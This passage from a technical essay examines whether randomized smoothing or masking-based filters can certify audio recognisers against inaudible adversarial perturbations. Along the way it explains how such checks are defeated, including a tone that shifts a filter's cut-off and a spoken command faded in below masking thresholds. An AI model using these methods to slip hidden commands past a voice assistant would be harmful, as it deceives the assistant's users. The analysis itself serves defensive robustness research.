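The total noise energy is lowest with a compromise, in which the energy at each frequency is proportional to the amplitude that the threshold allows there, rather than to the square of that amplitude. If a tenth of the components have thresholds 40 dB higher than the rest, this lowers the total by about 9 dB. The noise is still 12 dB louder than the song, so a recogniser is unlikely to give consistent results.

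### When the threshold changes with the song

Even if the noise were quiet enough, the smoothing proof would not apply if the song determined the noise's shape. The proof compares votes on x and x + δ under the same noise, but a system that computes a masking threshold from whatever it receives will add slightly different noise to the two recordings.

Eiras and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own method, which chooses the best noise for each image. Each certificate is valid for a model that always uses that noise, but may not hold for the overall system, which changes the noise from image to image. They therefore store earlier inputs with their certified regions and check new inputs against them. A music service might be able to do this for a fixed catalogue, but it would be much harder on a phone that picks up new sounds all day.

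How much may the noise vary? Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, show that in high dimensions it can hardly vary at all. If the noise level is σ₀ at the recording to certify and a lower level, σ₁, at its neighbour, their method can't certify the pair when

σ₁ / σ₀ < √(1 − 2√(−ln(1 − p) / N))

where N is the number of dimensions. For 80,000 samples and 99% agreement, the right-hand side is 0.992. A drop of 0.8% in the noise level, or 0.07 dB, is enough to rule out a certificate.

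Masking thresholds change by more than that. In the earlier example, adding a 44 dB tone just below the threshold raised the computed threshold by 0.5 dB at that frequency, so the original song would get 0.5 dB less noise there than the altered one. The limit is looser when only some components change, but by the same formula a 0.5 dB drop in about 1,600 of the 80,000 components would be too much.

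Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, got around the restriction for images. One smoothed model picks the noise level from a short list, and they prove that its choice stays the same for all nearby inputs. A second model uses that level to classify the image. The final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii.

A version for music might choose from a few noise shapes, such as one for dense rock and one for solo piano. But the model that picks the shape needs its own certificate, and in Sun and colleagues' design that model uses the same uniform noise for every input. Its certified radius would be far too small for a masking budget, and the final radius can't be larger than that. A defender who has the original song could compute the threshold from it and keep the noise fixed, but they could also just play the original.

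### Can a filter provide the proof?

A filter could in principle make all of this unnecessary. Suppose a filter M removes inaudible differences so thoroughly that

M(x + δ) = M(x) for every δ in B(x)

Any recogniser that comes next receives the same input in both cases, so it gives the same output. Nobody would have to analyse the network or add noise.

Dompteur's filter is somewhat similar, but its hard cut-off prevents such a proof. As in the earlier example of a 44 dB component, a faint addition can lift a deleted component over the cut-off, and the recogniser then receives the whole component. The closer the component is to the cut-off, the smaller the addition needs to be, so there is no limit to how much the filter can magnify a change.

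An attacker can also move the filter's cut-off. Adding a 61.6 dB tone in phase with the 70 dB tone at 1 kHz stays within the budget and raises the level there by 2.8 dB. This raises model 1's threshold at 1,160 Hz from 44.6 to 47.4 dB. If the song has a 46 dB component at 1,160 Hz, a filter with no margin keeps it before the change and deletes it afterwards, so the attacker has removed a sound from the recogniser's input without altering the song at that frequency.

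A gradual cut-off would be safer. For example, the filter could subtract the threshold's amplitude from each component's amplitude and set any negative result to zero. With a fixed threshold, a small change in the input would then change the output by at most the same amount. But the filter would still let through some change in every component above the threshold, so the network would need a certificate covering the remaining change.

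Rounding, as in MP3, doesn't solve the problem either. It erases changes that stay within a step, but a small change can push a component near the edge of one step into the next. If the rounding noise just reaches the masking threshold, a perturbation at the threshold can move a component by up to 0.29 of a step in either direction. That is enough to change the rounded value of about 58% of components if they are spread evenly across their steps.

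No filter can ignore every inaudible change to every recording and still leave the recogniser useful. A spoken command can be faded in from silence in steps so small that each change stays below the masking threshold of the recording before it. A filter that ignored all such changes would give the same output after every step, so the recogniser would receive the same input for silence as for the command at full volume.

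The same argument applies to a recogniser without a filter. If it can distinguish silence from a command, an inaudible change to some recording must alter its output. A certificate can therefore cover particular songs but not all possible recordings, and an assistant that relied on certificates would have to ignore the rest.
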